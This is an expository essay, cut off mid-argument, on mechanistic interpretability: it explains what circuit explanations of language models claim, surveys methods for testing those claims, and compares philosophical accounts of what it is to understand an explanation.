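# Understanding an interpretability explanation versus checking its claims

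## What a circuit explanation claims and what a reviewer is asked to judge

Mechanistic interpretability is AI research that tries to explain how a neural network produces its outputs by examining its internal workings. People design the procedure that trains a network, but they do not choose what the network learns. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that methods for explaining these internal workings lag behind what the networks can do. One common product of the field is the circuit explanation. A circuit is a subset of a network's parts, with the connections between them, that researchers hold responsible for a particular behaviour. A circuit explanation also states what each part does and how the parts together produce the behaviour.

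A reviewer who did not write the explanation, such as a journal referee, auditor, regulator or colleague, then has to judge whether it is good. The reviewer usually receives a diagram of boxes and arrows, a label for each box, and a list of experiments in which the researchers altered the network and recorded what changed. Barez and colleagues note recent calls for interpretability to produce falsifiable and reproducible claims, which would at least give the reviewer something definite to test. But a single diagram contains quite different kinds of claims, and telling them apart takes some knowledge of how researchers draw these diagrams.

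### From a network to a diagram

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces new tokens one at a time. Its layers of artificial neurons process the information held at each token, and its attention layers move information between tokens. Each neuron has a numerical value on a given text, called its activation. Most individual neurons are hard to interpret because a single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns of activity that they can interpret as representing something, such as "Texas".

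Anthropic gets its features by building a second, more readable network, which *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) calls the replacement model. Anthropic trains it to reproduce the outputs of the original's neuron layers, with a penalty that keeps most of its features inactive at any moment. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, the largest version had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

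The replacement model imitates the original imperfectly. For Haiku the normalised reconstruction error was 21.7 per cent, and for a smaller 18-layer research model the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on only half of a set of test prompts. So for each prompt they study, the researchers make a corrected copy of the replacement. They add "error nodes", which correct whatever the replacement got wrong, and hold the attention patterns fixed at those from the original's run. The corrected copy gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but it may compute that output in a different way, a problem Ameisen and colleagues raise themselves.

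An attribution graph is a diagram of this corrected copy at work on one prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the error nodes and the candidate outputs. An arrow from feature *s* to feature *t* has the weight

*A* = *a* × *w*

where *a* is the activation of *s* on this prompt and *w* is the strength of the connection from *s* to *t*. The weights of all the arrows that enter a feature add up to its total input. To take invented numbers: if a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 4 and a connection of 0.5 to a "Texas" feature, its arrow carries 2, and if the other arrows into "Texas" carry 3 between them, Dallas accounts for two fifths of the input. Fixing the attention patterns is what makes this simple addition possible. The price is that the graph records what information travelled from one token to another and leaves out why the network moved it.

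The raw graph is too large to read, so the researchers prune it to the nodes and arrows that most influence the output. They then group the remaining features by hand into supernodes, which they label and treat as single units. The boxes in a published diagram are normally supernodes.

All of this describes the replacement model. To find out whether the original network works the same way, researchers intervene on it by suppressing, amplifying or replacing an internal activation, then observe the effect on other features and the output.

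### The capital of the state containing Dallas

The standard example comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper in which Anthropic's researchers applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave the model the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continued with "Austin". A person would get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. A language model might do the same, or it might have memorised the ending from a similar sentence in training.

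Several features in the graph responded to text about Texas without being specific to Dallas or Austin, and the researchers grouped these into a "Texas" supernode. They grouped features into the "say Austin" supernode according to which words the features made the model more likely to produce. One of these features responds to passages about landmarks in central Texas, but its most relevant effect on this prompt is to make the model more likely to say "Austin". The researchers also created supernodes for "Dallas", "state", "capital" and "say a capital".

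In the simplified diagram, the Dallas features activate the Texas features, with some help from "state". Separately, "capital" activates "say a capital". The Texas features and "say a capital" together raise the probability of "Austin", partly through direct connections to the output and partly through "say Austin". Another arrow goes directly from "Dallas" to "say Austin", bypassing the Texas features.

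The researchers then suppressed the supernodes one at a time in the original model. Suppressing "Dallas" reduced the activity of the Texas features but barely changed "say a capital". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that the model had given "Austin" a probability of 98 per cent before the suppression, and that its top answers afterwards were the capitals of other states, Albany (34 per cent) and Sacramento (33 per cent). Suppressing "say a capital" made the model continue with something other than a capital.

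In the best-known experiment, the researchers ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found the features that appeared where the Texas features had been, which they labelled "California". They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento" with a probability of 97 per cent. With Georgia features taken from a prompt about Savannah, it answered "Atlanta" (78 per cent). The swap also worked for places that are not American states. The model answered "Victoria" for British Columbia (92 per cent), "Beijing" for China (66 per cent) and "Constantinople" for the Byzantine Empire (93 per cent). These swaps needed an amplification factor of 8, compared with 2 for California and Georgia. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that such features may fit less naturally into the mechanism that this prompt activates.

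Other groups have since found similar circuits in other models, so the example is probably not a quirk of Haiku. In a joint review by researchers from five organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report the path through Texas in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, again alongside shortcuts from Dallas to Austin. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, describe very similar two-step circuitry in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The example is still an unusually clean case. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples come from the successes.

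### Five kinds of claim

A reviewer of the Dallas explanation is asked to accept five kinds of claims: labels, links, grouping, coverage and organisation.

A *label* claim is that a feature stands for a certain thing. The evidence is mostly texts on which the feature is active and the words it promotes. The label "Texas" is a good but loose match. One feature in the group responds to text about law and government in Texas, and the label omits law and government because they play no part in this prompt, though Lindsey and colleagues point out that they might in another. Labels can also be wrong. In a study of arithmetic, Ameisen and colleagues at first thought a feature represented sums ending in 5, when it actually responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. The two are easy to confuse from the sample texts alone.

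A *link* claim is that one part drives another, for example that "Dallas" drives "Texas". An arrow in the graph establishes this only for the replacement model. It remains a hypothesis about the original network until someone tests it by intervening there. A missing arrow is also a claim. The diagram has no arrow from "Dallas" to "say a capital", and the suppression experiment supports both that absence and the arrow from "Dallas" to "Texas".

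*Grouping* is the claim that several features act as one unit, so that the differences among them do not matter for this behaviour. Choosing the groups takes a good deal of judgement. Ameisen and colleagues grouped features by whichever shared property mattered for the point they were making. They wanted the members to promote one another and to push later features in the same direction, and they found no automatic method that could produce all the groupings they needed. They did not try to score the results, and left readers to decide whether the groups were sensible. Arora and colleagues have since proposed a procedure that clusters features by the inputs they depend on and the outputs they favour, partly to avoid grouping features with opposite effects. The swap experiment is limited evidence for the grouping because it acted on all the Texas features together, and could have succeeded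 even if one or two of them had been doing nothing.

The *coverage* claim is that whatever the explanation leaves out does not matter for the behaviour. The omissions here include the pruned nodes, the error nodes, the formation of the attention patterns, and any feature that mattered because it was inactive. Researchers also drop many features that register only something obvious, such as that a prompt contains arithmetic, even though the network needs them. The simplified diagram also omits a more puzzling feature that Lindsey and colleagues found late in the network, which pushes against "Austin" in just those situations where "Austin" is the likely next word. They suspect that it helps to regulate the model's confidence but are uncertain of its exact role.

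Readers can easily assume that the diagram covers more than its makers intended. Lindsey and colleagues say that even their successful case studies capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, and Ameisen and colleagues deliberately did not measure how much of the behaviour their simplified diagrams account for. They need only the narrower claim that nothing they omitted would overturn the story about Texas. Before judging an explanation, a reviewer has to work out whether it makes this narrower claim or a broader one about coverage, which is not always clear.

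The *organisation* claim is that the parts combine into one procedure: the model finds the state, then finds that state's capital. No single box or arrow represents this claim, because it covers the order of the steps and the answer's dependence on the middle one, which the swap was designed to test. The claim is also more qualified than "Dallas, Texas, Austin" suggests. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model does genuine two-step reasoning alongside a shortcut, shown by the arrow that bypasses Texas.

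Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compare an attribution graph to an execution trace, a record of one run of a program. The graph can show the steps by which the model reached Austin on this prompt, but it does not directly reveal how the model stores facts about cities and states in general. Identifying a general procedure requires looking at many prompts. *MicroLens* (2026) reports an experiment of this sort on a different model, Gemma-3-4B-it, with 25 questions about American cities that the model answers correctly. Using a technique for reading intermediate layers, the researchers could identify the state before the capital in 92 per cent of cases, typically at layer 23 of 34 for the state and layer 27 for the capital. In most of its mistakes, the model gave the state instead of the capital, such as "Florida" when asked about Tampa. This is roughly how a two-step procedure should fail,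 but it is evidence about Gemma and does not settle how general the procedure is in Haiku.

### Two things a reviewer might achieve

A reviewer could take these claims one at a time and establish that each is true or passes a stated test. The reviewer could confirm that the Texas features respond to text about Texas, that suppressing "Dallas" lowers them, and that the swap produces "Sacramento". This is checking, or verification, and it does not require the reviewer to see why the results came out as they did.

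A reviewer can also understand the explanation, which means seeing how its claims fit together. Such a reviewer can say why the model still named state capitals when its "Dallas" features were suppressed, and why it stopped naming capitals when its "say a capital" features were suppressed. They could also make a fair guess at the result of suppressing both at once, an experiment that is not on the list. Arora and colleagues have something similar in mind when they write that finding and verifying a circuit still leaves much work to do. The remaining questions are what role each node plays, whether the steps amount to an algorithm that a person could follow, and whether anything learned from the circuit carries over to other outputs.

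## How the individual claims are checked

Reviewers check the claims in an explanation one at a time, using tests that range from a single intervention to a mathematical proof. Stricter tests generally apply to smaller networks or narrower behaviours, so a reviewer often has to choose between a weak result about the system of interest and a strong result about something simpler.

### Testing one part

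A common test of a single part is activation patching. Researchers take two prompts that call for different answers, such as the Dallas sentence and the same sentence with Oakland. They run the network on the Oakland prompt but give one part, *k*, the activation it had on the Dallas prompt. The result is a number:

effect of *k* = score with *k* replaced − score without the replacement

The score might be how strongly the network favours "Austin" over "Sacramento". A large effect on the score is evidence that *k* carries information that matters to the answer. This supports a link claim for that pair of prompts, but it is much weaker evidence about what *k* represents.

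A network gives every possible next token a raw number, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that switching the score between logits and probabilities can reverse the ranking of important parts. A badly chosen second prompt can also push the network into unusual internal states and create effects unrelated to its normal operation.

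### Scoring a whole circuit

Researchers often test a circuit as a whole using three criteria from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). The paper studies GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, on a task called indirect object identification. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary".

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, the units that make up its attention layers. The explanation uses 26 of them, which the researchers sorted into seven classes. For example, "name-mover" heads promote the right name, and "S-inhibition" heads suppress the wrong one, the subject of the sentence. The organisation claim is roughly that the network finds the names, rules out the one that appears twice and outputs the other. The coverage claim is that the remaining 118 heads do not matter for this task.

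For each sentence, the score is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Let *F*(*M*) be the average score of the full network *M* over many such sentences, and *F*(*C*) the average score of the circuit *C* when researchers run it without the rest of the network. The symbol ∖ means "without". The criteria are then:

- **Faithfulness:** |*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)| is small.
- **Completeness:** for every set *K* of parts in the circuit, |*F*(*C*∖*K*) − *F*(*M*∖*K*)| is small.
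- **Minimality:** for every part *v* in the circuit, there is some set *K* of other parts in the circuit for which |*F*(*C*∖(*K* ∪ {*v*})) − *F*(*C*∖*K*)| is large.

Faithfulness measures how well the circuit matches the network when both are intact. Completeness measures whether they still agree after researchers remove the same parts from both. If the network has backup heads that take over when the name-mover heads fail, a circuit that omits them could still be perfectly faithful. But once researchers remove the name-movers from both, the full network would still answer "Mary" and the circuit would not. Minimality measures whether the circuit needs every part it includes. Researchers test each part after removing a set *K* of other parts, because a backup head looks useless until the heads it backs up are removed.

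Checking completeness fully would take a lot of computation because 26 heads have about 67 million possible subsets, so in practice researchers search for a subset that violates it without trying them all. Wang and colleagues concluded that the three criteria support their explanation but also point to gaps in it.

A faithful circuit matches the network, including its mistakes. GPT-2 small got 79.7 per cent of these prompts right in a run reported in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), so a perfectly faithful circuit would fail on the same 20.3 per cent. Matching average scores do not guarantee this. If the network scored 4 on one sentence and 2 on another, and the circuit scored 2 and 4, both averages would be 3 and the circuit would look perfectly faithful. Averaging the absolute difference on each sentence would give 2 and reveal the mismatch.

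Other researchers define faithfulness as the proportion of the network's behaviour that the circuit explains, so a perfect score is 1. Scores can exceed 1, so a higher score is not always better. One circuit in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) scored 3.48 because it favoured its answer far more strongly than the full network did. A reviewer therefore needs to find out which quantity "faithfulness" refers to in a given paper.

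These criteria mainly test coverage, and minimality adds evidence that each part matters. They do not test labels, so every score would have been the same if Wang and colleagues had called the name-mover heads something else or drawn the seven classes differently.

### Testing what the parts carry

Causal scrubbing, a method from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, comes closer to testing the labels. It relies on the fact that a hypothesis about a network implies that some activations are interchangeable. If the "Texas" features carry only the identity of the state, their activations on a prompt about Houston should work just as well as their activations on the Dallas prompt.

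In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues describe a way to test claims about what information each part of a model carries and how the model combines it. The researcher states these claims as a hypothesis. The algorithm then replaces activations with those from randomly chosen inputs that the hypothesis treats as equivalent, and measures how much of the original performance remains. A serious error in a label, a link or the coverage claim should reduce performance, although the drop alone may not show which claim is wrong.

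The test is easier to pass when the hypothesis lets the algorithm replace fewer activations. A hypothesis that every activation matters and none are interchangeable passes automatically, because the algorithm has nothing to replace. A reviewer should therefore check how much the hypothesis allowed the algorithm to change, as well as the final score.

Lan and colleagues describe an online comment in which a researcher applied causal scrubbing to the indirect-object explanation. The test recovered only fractions of the original logit difference, a less favourable result than the faithfulness score. The commenter was unsure how to interpret the numbers, so the result is a reason to be careful with the explanation but does not refute it.

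### Comparing a circuit with chance

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, give the indirect-object circuit's faithfulness score as 0.2 and point out that it is hard to interpret without a reference point. They proposed three strict statistical tests:

- **Equivalence:** on a random prompt, the circuit and the full network should have about the same chance of scoring higher. With their tolerance of 0.1, the circuit should win between 40 and 60 per cent of the time.
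- **Independence:** after researchers remove the circuit, the performance of what remains should have no statistical relationship with the performance of the full network. A relationship means that the circuit left something relevant out.
- **Minimality:** removing any edge (a connection between two parts) should change the circuit's performance more than removing most edges from random paths that the researchers add to the circuit and presume to be useless.

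They applied the tests to six circuits. Two came from artificial networks into which researchers had written a known algorithm, and these behaved as a correct circuit should. The other four came from trained networks. A circuit for induction, which means continuing a pattern that appeared earlier in the text, passed the tests for independence and minimality. A circuit for completing the documentation of computer code passed only minimality. The indirect-object circuit and a circuit for comparing years passed none of the three tests.

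The indirect-object circuit is still far from arbitrary. Shi and colleagues also compared it with random circuits of various sizes and found it significantly more faithful than those containing 90 per cent of the network. But they could delete about 20 per cent of its edges, and about half the edges of the year-comparison circuit, without much effect on faithfulness. The indirect-object explanation seems to identify something real but include parts it does not need.

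Passing a test of equivalence or independence means only that the test found no significant difference or relationship, which can also happen when the experiment is too small to detect one. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often their tests miss a real problem.

Surprisingly, Shi and colleagues found that removing the entire network did less damage than removing the indirect-object circuit alone. When researchers remove a part of a network, the parts that read from it still need some input, so researchers supply zero, the removed part's average activation, or its activation on an altered prompt. Shi and colleagues got the surprising result when they used altered prompts, but not when they used zeros.

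*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) examines this problem, with the indirect-object circuit as one of its case studies. The researchers tried small, apparently reasonable variations in how they removed parts, and often got significantly different faithfulness scores. The score can also change with the prompts. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), a circuit that an automatic method found on sentences about two people had a faithfulness score of 0.07 on those sentences and −0.62 on sentences about three people. A faithfulness score therefore applies to a particular circuit, way of removing parts and set of prompts, and may not hold if any of them changes.

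### Comparing each step with the network

All the circuit scores so far look at the final output. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, also test the steps in between. They treat the network as a chain of stages and the explanation as a program with the same number of steps. The researcher must supply a way of translating the network's activations into the program's symbols, and a way of translating the symbols back into activations. They then set out four conditions, or axioms:

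- **Component equivalence:** starting from the network's own state before a stage, the program's matching step predicts the state after it.
- **Prefix equivalence:** starting from the original input, the program's first *i* steps together predict the network's state after stage *i*.
- **Component replaceability:** replacing one stage of the network with the matching step leaves the final output unchanged.
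- **Prefix replaceability:** replacing the first *i* stages with the first *i* steps leaves the final output unchanged.

Each condition must hold with a probability of at least 1 − ε, where ε is an error rate that the researcher estimates from test inputs. Prefix equivalence, for example, is

Pr[α(network's state after stage *i*) = result of the program's first *i* steps] ≥ 1 − ε

where α is the translation into symbols. The conditions on single components do not guarantee those on prefixes, because errors can accumulate. If 20 steps are each wrong on 5 per cent of inputs, and always on different inputs, the complete program could be wrong every time.

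Palumbo and colleagues trained a small network on a logic puzzle called 2-SAT. The input is a list of ten conditions such as "*x*₀ is true or *x*₂ is false", and the network must determine whether any assignment of true and false to five variables satisfies them all. It answered 99.76 per cent of test puzzles correctly. According to their explanation, the first half of the network converts the text into a list of conditions. In the second half, 34 neurons test the list against different assignments, and the network answers "satisfiable" if any of those neurons is strongly active.

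For the first step, the translated state matched the program's list on every test puzzle if order within each condition is ignored. When the researchers replaced this half of the network with the program's version, about 4.2 per cent of final answers changed.

The researchers had two versions of the second step. In the simpler one, a neuron responds if any assignment on its list satisfies the puzzle. In the more complicated one, some assignments could make a neuron less active. The simpler version was worse at predicting which neurons were active, with an error rate of 30.9 per cent against 18.2 per cent. But substituting it into the network changed only about 0.3 per cent of the answers, compared with 1.3 per cent for the complicated version, so a reviewer who looked only at outputs would have preferred the version that describes the neurons less accurately.

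The results also depend on how closely the states have to match. Palumbo and colleagues tested an existing explanation of a network that does modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock). The explanation matched perfectly when they ignored differences in internal state that had no later effect. When they required the values to agree to one decimal place, its second step failed on essentially every input. Either standard could be reasonable, but the reviewer needs to know which one the researchers used.

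### Proving that a circuit matches

Every test so far uses a sample of inputs, so there could always be a failure outside the sample. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, found circuits in image-recognition networks that provably match the full network throughout a region of inputs. For every input *z* within a chosen distance of some example images, they require

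‖*C*(*z*) − *M*(*z*)‖ ≤ δ

where *C*(*z*) and *M*(*z*) are the outputs of the circuit and the network, and δ is the largest difference they will tolerate. They join the network and the circuit into one larger network that feeds the same input to both. A verification program then tries to establish that no input in the region makes the outputs differ by more than δ. The region contains infinitely many possible images, so nobody could test them individually.

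Hadad and colleagues compared this method with an ordinary one that checks the circuit only on sampled inputs. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the ordinary circuits stayed within the tolerance throughout the region in only 19.2 per cent of cases. On TaxiNet, another image dataset, the figure was 9.5 per cent. The new circuits stayed within the tolerance in every case and were only slightly larger, averaging about 16 neurons on MNIST against about 13 for the ordinary circuits. Computing time rose from 0.31 seconds to roughly ten minutes per circuit. The researchers say that current verification tools cannot handle state-of-the-art models.

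They also show that "minimal" can mean several things. Their toy network takes two bits, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and always outputs *x*₂. Its six parts compute *x*₂, *x*₁, *x*₁, *x*₁⊕*x*₂, *x*₁⊕*x*₂ and 0, where ⊕ is "exclusive or", which gives 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1. The network combines the six results with ⊕.

The circuit made of *x*₂, *x*₁ and *x*₁ gives the right output because the two copies of *x*₁ cancel, and removing any one part breaks it. It still isn't minimal in a stronger sense, since removing both copies of *x*₁ leaves a circuit that works. The circuit made of *x*₁ and *x*₁⊕*x*₂ has no removable subset of parts, but it is twice as large as the smallest working circuit, *x*₂ alone. These last two circuits compute the same output in different ways, so rival explanations can pass the same test.

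### What "over a declared domain" excludes

Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, uses a solver, a program that decides whether any values can satisfy a set of logical and arithmetical conditions. He writes down a simple rule for what a circuit should do and asks the solver for an input on which the circuit and the rule disagree. If none exists, he has a proof that they agree on every input in the domain. If one does, the solver returns it as a counterexample. (Compact proofs use formal proof for a different purpose, to guarantee a minimum level of performance for a network.)

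A solver can catch errors that ordinary testing misses. In one of Somani's experiments, a proposed rule for tracking quotation marks agreed with every example in his dataset, but the solver found a three-character input on which the rule and the circuit chose different marks.

His largest result is for a network about the size of GPT-2 small, on the task of closing a quotation with the right mark, single or double. He first removed the network's normalisation steps, which rescale activations and make proofs harder, then looked for a circuit in the modified network. The best one had 17 edges and agreed with the correct answer on 511 of 512 new prompts, which is excellent by the usual standards but not exact. For a similar task with brackets, he got exact agreement only by keeping all 144 attention heads.

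He therefore changed the network further. He replaced the relevant attention heads with short programs, and adjusted only the weights through which those programs read from the network and write back to it. The final circuit has three edges. They run from the input to the first neuron layer, from there to one of the programs, and from the program to the output. Somani verified four properties of it over 1,280 prompts:

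- It chooses the right mark on all of them.
- Changes that should not matter, such as different words inside the quotation, do not change its choice.
- Removing any one of the edges makes it fail on 640 of the prompts.
- Its choice survives any change of up to 0.01 in each number of its final internal state.

The whole verification took 67 seconds.

These guarantees apply only to the declared domain, here those 1,280 prompts. Somani reports that the solver found a counterexample on a short artificial input outside it. The guarantees also cover only the choice between two quotation marks, so the full model could prefer some other word without contradicting the proof. And they concern the rebuilt network, so they do not show that the original works this way.

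Even within the domain, the proof does not settle the coverage claim. When Somani switched off the programs in the rebuilt network, the network still chose the right mark on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts, because the original network already had another way of doing the task. The circuit does what he proved it does, but it explains only part of why the network gets these prompts right.

Somani agrees that running 1,280 prompts would be enough to compare the circuit's choices with the rule. The solver's proof adds most on the last property, which covers infinitely many possible disturbances to the internal state.

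### Checklists for auditors

Lan and colleagues want the field to develop shared guidelines on which tests reviewers should expect, which researchers would debate and revise on an open platform. As an example, they offer a ten-item checklist for papers that claim to have found a minimal circuit. Under this checklist, researchers would provide evidence that the circuit is sufficient and necessary for the behaviour and that the result holds on new data. They would also report whether they tried different random seeds, and whether they checked if the order of removal changes the final circuit when two parts look equally dispensable.

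They built a tool that gives the checklist and a written explanation to a language model, which judges whether the explanation contains evidence for each item. A toy explanation of the indirect-object circuit passed eight items and failed the two about random seeds and ties. The tool judges only the written explanation and doesn't rerun anything, so it would not detect on its own that a fifth of a circuit's edges were unnecessary.

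Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour, and they want the guidelines to be only one consideration among many. They give an imaginary example in which auditors check a study of a medical model that flags possible heart attacks. The auditors find no problems with the prompts and baselines, and they reproduce the main results. But the researchers had measured only the probability of the label "urgent". When the auditors use the difference in logits instead, several supposedly important parts of the model turn out to have no effect or the opposite effect. The central claim therefore fails, which the auditors would have missed if they had only reproduced the published numbers.

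### Which test bears on which claim

These methods test grouping claims least, and most of them never test labels. Nearly every method gives some evidence about the organisation claim, but none tests it directly. Researchers cannot switch off "find the state, then find its capital" as they can switch off a feature. They have to predict what should happen if the claim is true, such as the model answering "Sacramento" after a swap, and check whether it does.

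| Test | Label | Link | Grouping | Coverage | Organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Weak evidence | Yes, for the prompts used | Only if researchers patch the group together | No | Through predicted changes in output |
| Faithfulness, completeness and minimality | No | Shows that a part matters | No | Yes, on average over the prompts used | Through the circuit's output |
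| Causal scrubbing | Yes, where the label implies that activations are interchangeable | Yes | Only if the hypothesis treats the group as a unit | Yes, for the inputs used | Through performance after the replacements |
| Tests of Shi and colleagues | No | Shows which edges are unnecessary | No | Yes, statistically | Through the circuit's output |
| Axioms of Palumbo and colleagues | Yes, through the translation into symbols | Yes, between stages | No | Yes, statistically | Through intermediate states and output |
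| Provable circuits of Hadad and colleagues | No | Shows that parts are necessary | No | Yes, throughout a region of inputs | Through the circuit's output |
| Solver checks of Somani | No | Shows that each edge is necessary for some prompts | No | No, since other routes may exist | Through agreement with a stated rule on the declared prompts |

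## What it is to understand an explanation

Suppose a reviewer has tested every claim in the Dallas explanation and all of them passed. Philosophers disagree about what, if anything, the reviewer still needs to understand why the model answered "Austin".

One answer, with roots at least as old as Aristotle, is that to understand why something happened is to know its cause. Modern philosophers wrote much more about knowledge than about understanding. Some were wary of understanding, including Carl Hempel, who shaped twentieth-century thinking about scientific explanation. He pointed out that a poor explanation can make people feel they understand. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), interest revived towards the end of the century, and philosophers of science took up the subject in earnest after Henk de Regt distinguished understanding from the feeling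 of understanding, arguing that a person can have either without the other.

### Three reviewers of one circuit

Three imaginary reviewers of the Dallas circuit give the philosophical accounts something to disagree about.

The *memoriser* is a reviewer who has memorised every verified claim, including the result of every suppression and swap, down to the percentages. But the memoriser has no answer when asked about an experiment those claims don't cover, such as suppressing "Dallas" and "say a capital" together.

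The *predictor* remembers few of the figures. Asked about the same experiment, they reason that without "Dallas" the model loses the information about the state, and without "say a capital" it loses its tendency to name a capital, so it will probably output something that is neither "Austin" nor any other capital. If only the Texas features are suppressed, the predictor expects "Austin" to become less likely but to keep some support, because one arrow runs directly from "Dallas" to "say Austin". These predictions could be wrong, but they follow from the diagram.

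The *enthusiast* finds the story natural and isn't puzzled by it, since a person would work out the answer the same way. When asked what happens if researchers suppress "say a capital", the enthusiast replies that the model will still output "Austin" because it still has the information that Dallas is in Texas. In fact, the model did not output a capital.

Most people would probably say that only the predictor understands the explanation. The main philosophical accounts support this judgment for different reasons, so they imply different answers in harder cases.

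### What the predictor has

Alison Hills treats understanding why as a set of abilities. One of her examples, which Grimm discusses in *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, supposes that eating meat is wrong. A person learns from a reliable authority that it is wrong, and that the reason is that animals suffer under modern farming methods. Hills grants that this person may know both things. But if asked about fish, or about animals reared in better conditions, the person may have no idea what to say. Someone who understood the reason could extend it to such cases. In her later work, Hills calls this "cognitive control", the ability to manipulate a reason and its conclusion in thought, for example by drawing inferences from the relation between them. Like the person who defers to the authority, the memoriser has learned correct "because" claims but cannot apply them to other cases.

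Grimm asks what a person must grasp to have such abilities. He starts from an example by Duncan Pritchard, in which a house burns down and a fire chief tells the owner's young son that faulty wiring caused the fire. The boy believes this on good authority, so he seems to know the cause. But Pritchard doubts that the boy understands why the house burned down, because the boy has no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire.

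Grimm replies that there are two ways to know a cause. The boy might simply accept the chief's statement. Or he might grasp how the fire depended on the wiring, and so see that the house would not have burned down if the wires had been sound, other things being equal. Grimm thinks the second way is enough for some understanding, and that anyone who has it can answer what the philosopher James Woodward called "What if things were different?" questions. The chief can answer many more of these questions than the boy and therefore understands more.

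Grimm makes the same point about chopping onions. Most people partly understand why their eyes water, because they know that the onions are responsible. A chemist who knows which sulphur compounds cause it can also predict what would happen with another vegetable that contained them, or with an onion bred to lack them. Similarly, a reviewer who grasps only that the model's answer depended on the word "Dallas" understands the Dallas circuit a little. A reviewer who also grasps the role of the Texas features understands it better, and one who can also account for the shortcut understands it better still.

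Dependence is not always causal, and Grimm adopts Jaegwon Kim's idea that there are several kinds. Xanthippe became a widow because Socrates died, but his death did not cause her widowhood in the way that a spark causes a fire. The properties of a whole can also depend on those of its parts. A circuit explanation contains at least two kinds of dependence. "Texas" depends causally on "Dallas", while the activity of the "Texas" supernode depends on the activity of its features because it consists of nothing else. A reviewer who confuses the two might mistake the supernode for an extra component that the features switch on.

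Jonathan Kvanvig also puts the grasp of connections at the centre. For him, understanding lies in how a person combines pieces of information into a unified body. Truth matters to him, but how the person reached it matters much less. In one of his examples, someone reads a history of the Comanche that is full of errors, and the reader's dyslexia happens to turn every error into a truth. Kvanvig holds that this reader can come to understand the history. Pritchard, Grimm and Kareem Khalifa all object that nobody can gain understanding through such extreme luck. If Kvanvig is right, a reviewer could understand a circuit from a careless report that happened to be accurate, without anyone having checked its claims.

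In *No Understanding without Explanation*, Strevens (2013) offers what he calls the simple view, that understanding a phenomenon scientifically means grasping a correct explanation of it. This requires grasping both that the statements in the explanation are true and that they fit together in the way an explanation requires. He imagines someone who knows Newton's laws and has heard from a reliable source that, given certain background conditions, they entail Kepler's laws of planetary motion. This person knows every part of the explanation and that the parts make up a valid argument. But Strevens says they do not understand Kepler's laws if they cannot see how the argument works.

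Strevens leaves open what grasping is, calling the question perhaps the deepest in philosophy, so his view gives a reviewer no direct way to tell whether someone has grasped something. He also doubts that people who grasp something can always put it into words. Someone who has played with an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system, may understand why planets sometimes seem to move backwards across the sky but be unable to explain it without the device. A test that relies on fluent answers could therefore fail some people who understand.

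De Regt's account is more practical. According to *Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience* (Chirimuuta 2018), he considers a theory intelligible to the scientists who use it if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without doing the exact calculations. He and Dennis Dieks contrast such a theory with an oracle, which predicts perfectly but gives no idea of how it arrives at its predictions.

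For a circuit, the network itself can serve as the oracle. A reviewer with access to the model could suppress "Dallas", run the model and find that it outputs "Albany" with a probability of 34 per cent. The predictor could not have produced that figure, but could have said beforehand that the model would probably name the capital of another state, which is the kind of consequence de Regt has in mind. He also holds that intelligibility depends on people's skills and background knowledge, so the same diagram could be intelligible to an interpretability researcher but not to a regulator.

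In *Understanding as Compression*, Wilkenfeld argues that the predictor has an advantage because they need to remember so little. By his definition, one person understands something better than another to the extent that they can generate more useful information about it from a smaller, accurate representation. He describes a fellow graduate student who memorised an entire proof about a system of logic so that he could write it out quickly in an exam. If the student had forgotten even one trivial step in the middle, he would have been lost. A trained logician remembers the proof's strategy and the system's rules, and works out the rest.

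The swap experiments show what compression means for a circuit. The memoriser has to store each result as a separate fact. The predictor can store one rule, that the model names the capital of whichever place researchers swap in for Texas, and apply it to Florida. The rule is incomplete because it doesn't imply that places outside the United States would need a stronger push. Wilkenfeld adds that the compression has to help people. A computer might save space by noting that a proof contains a long run of similar symbols, but that would not help anyone follow it. Researchers have turned the link between understanding and short descriptions into a numerical measure for very small networks.

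### Is understanding only more knowledge?

The case of the memoriser is an argument that understanding is more than knowing a large number of true claims. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* uses a similar figure, a student who memorises a stack of facts from a textbook. Set out step by step, the argument runs:

1. The memoriser knows every claim in the explanation, including the claims that one thing happened because of another.
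2. The memoriser cannot say, even roughly, what would happen in any case that the claims do not mention.
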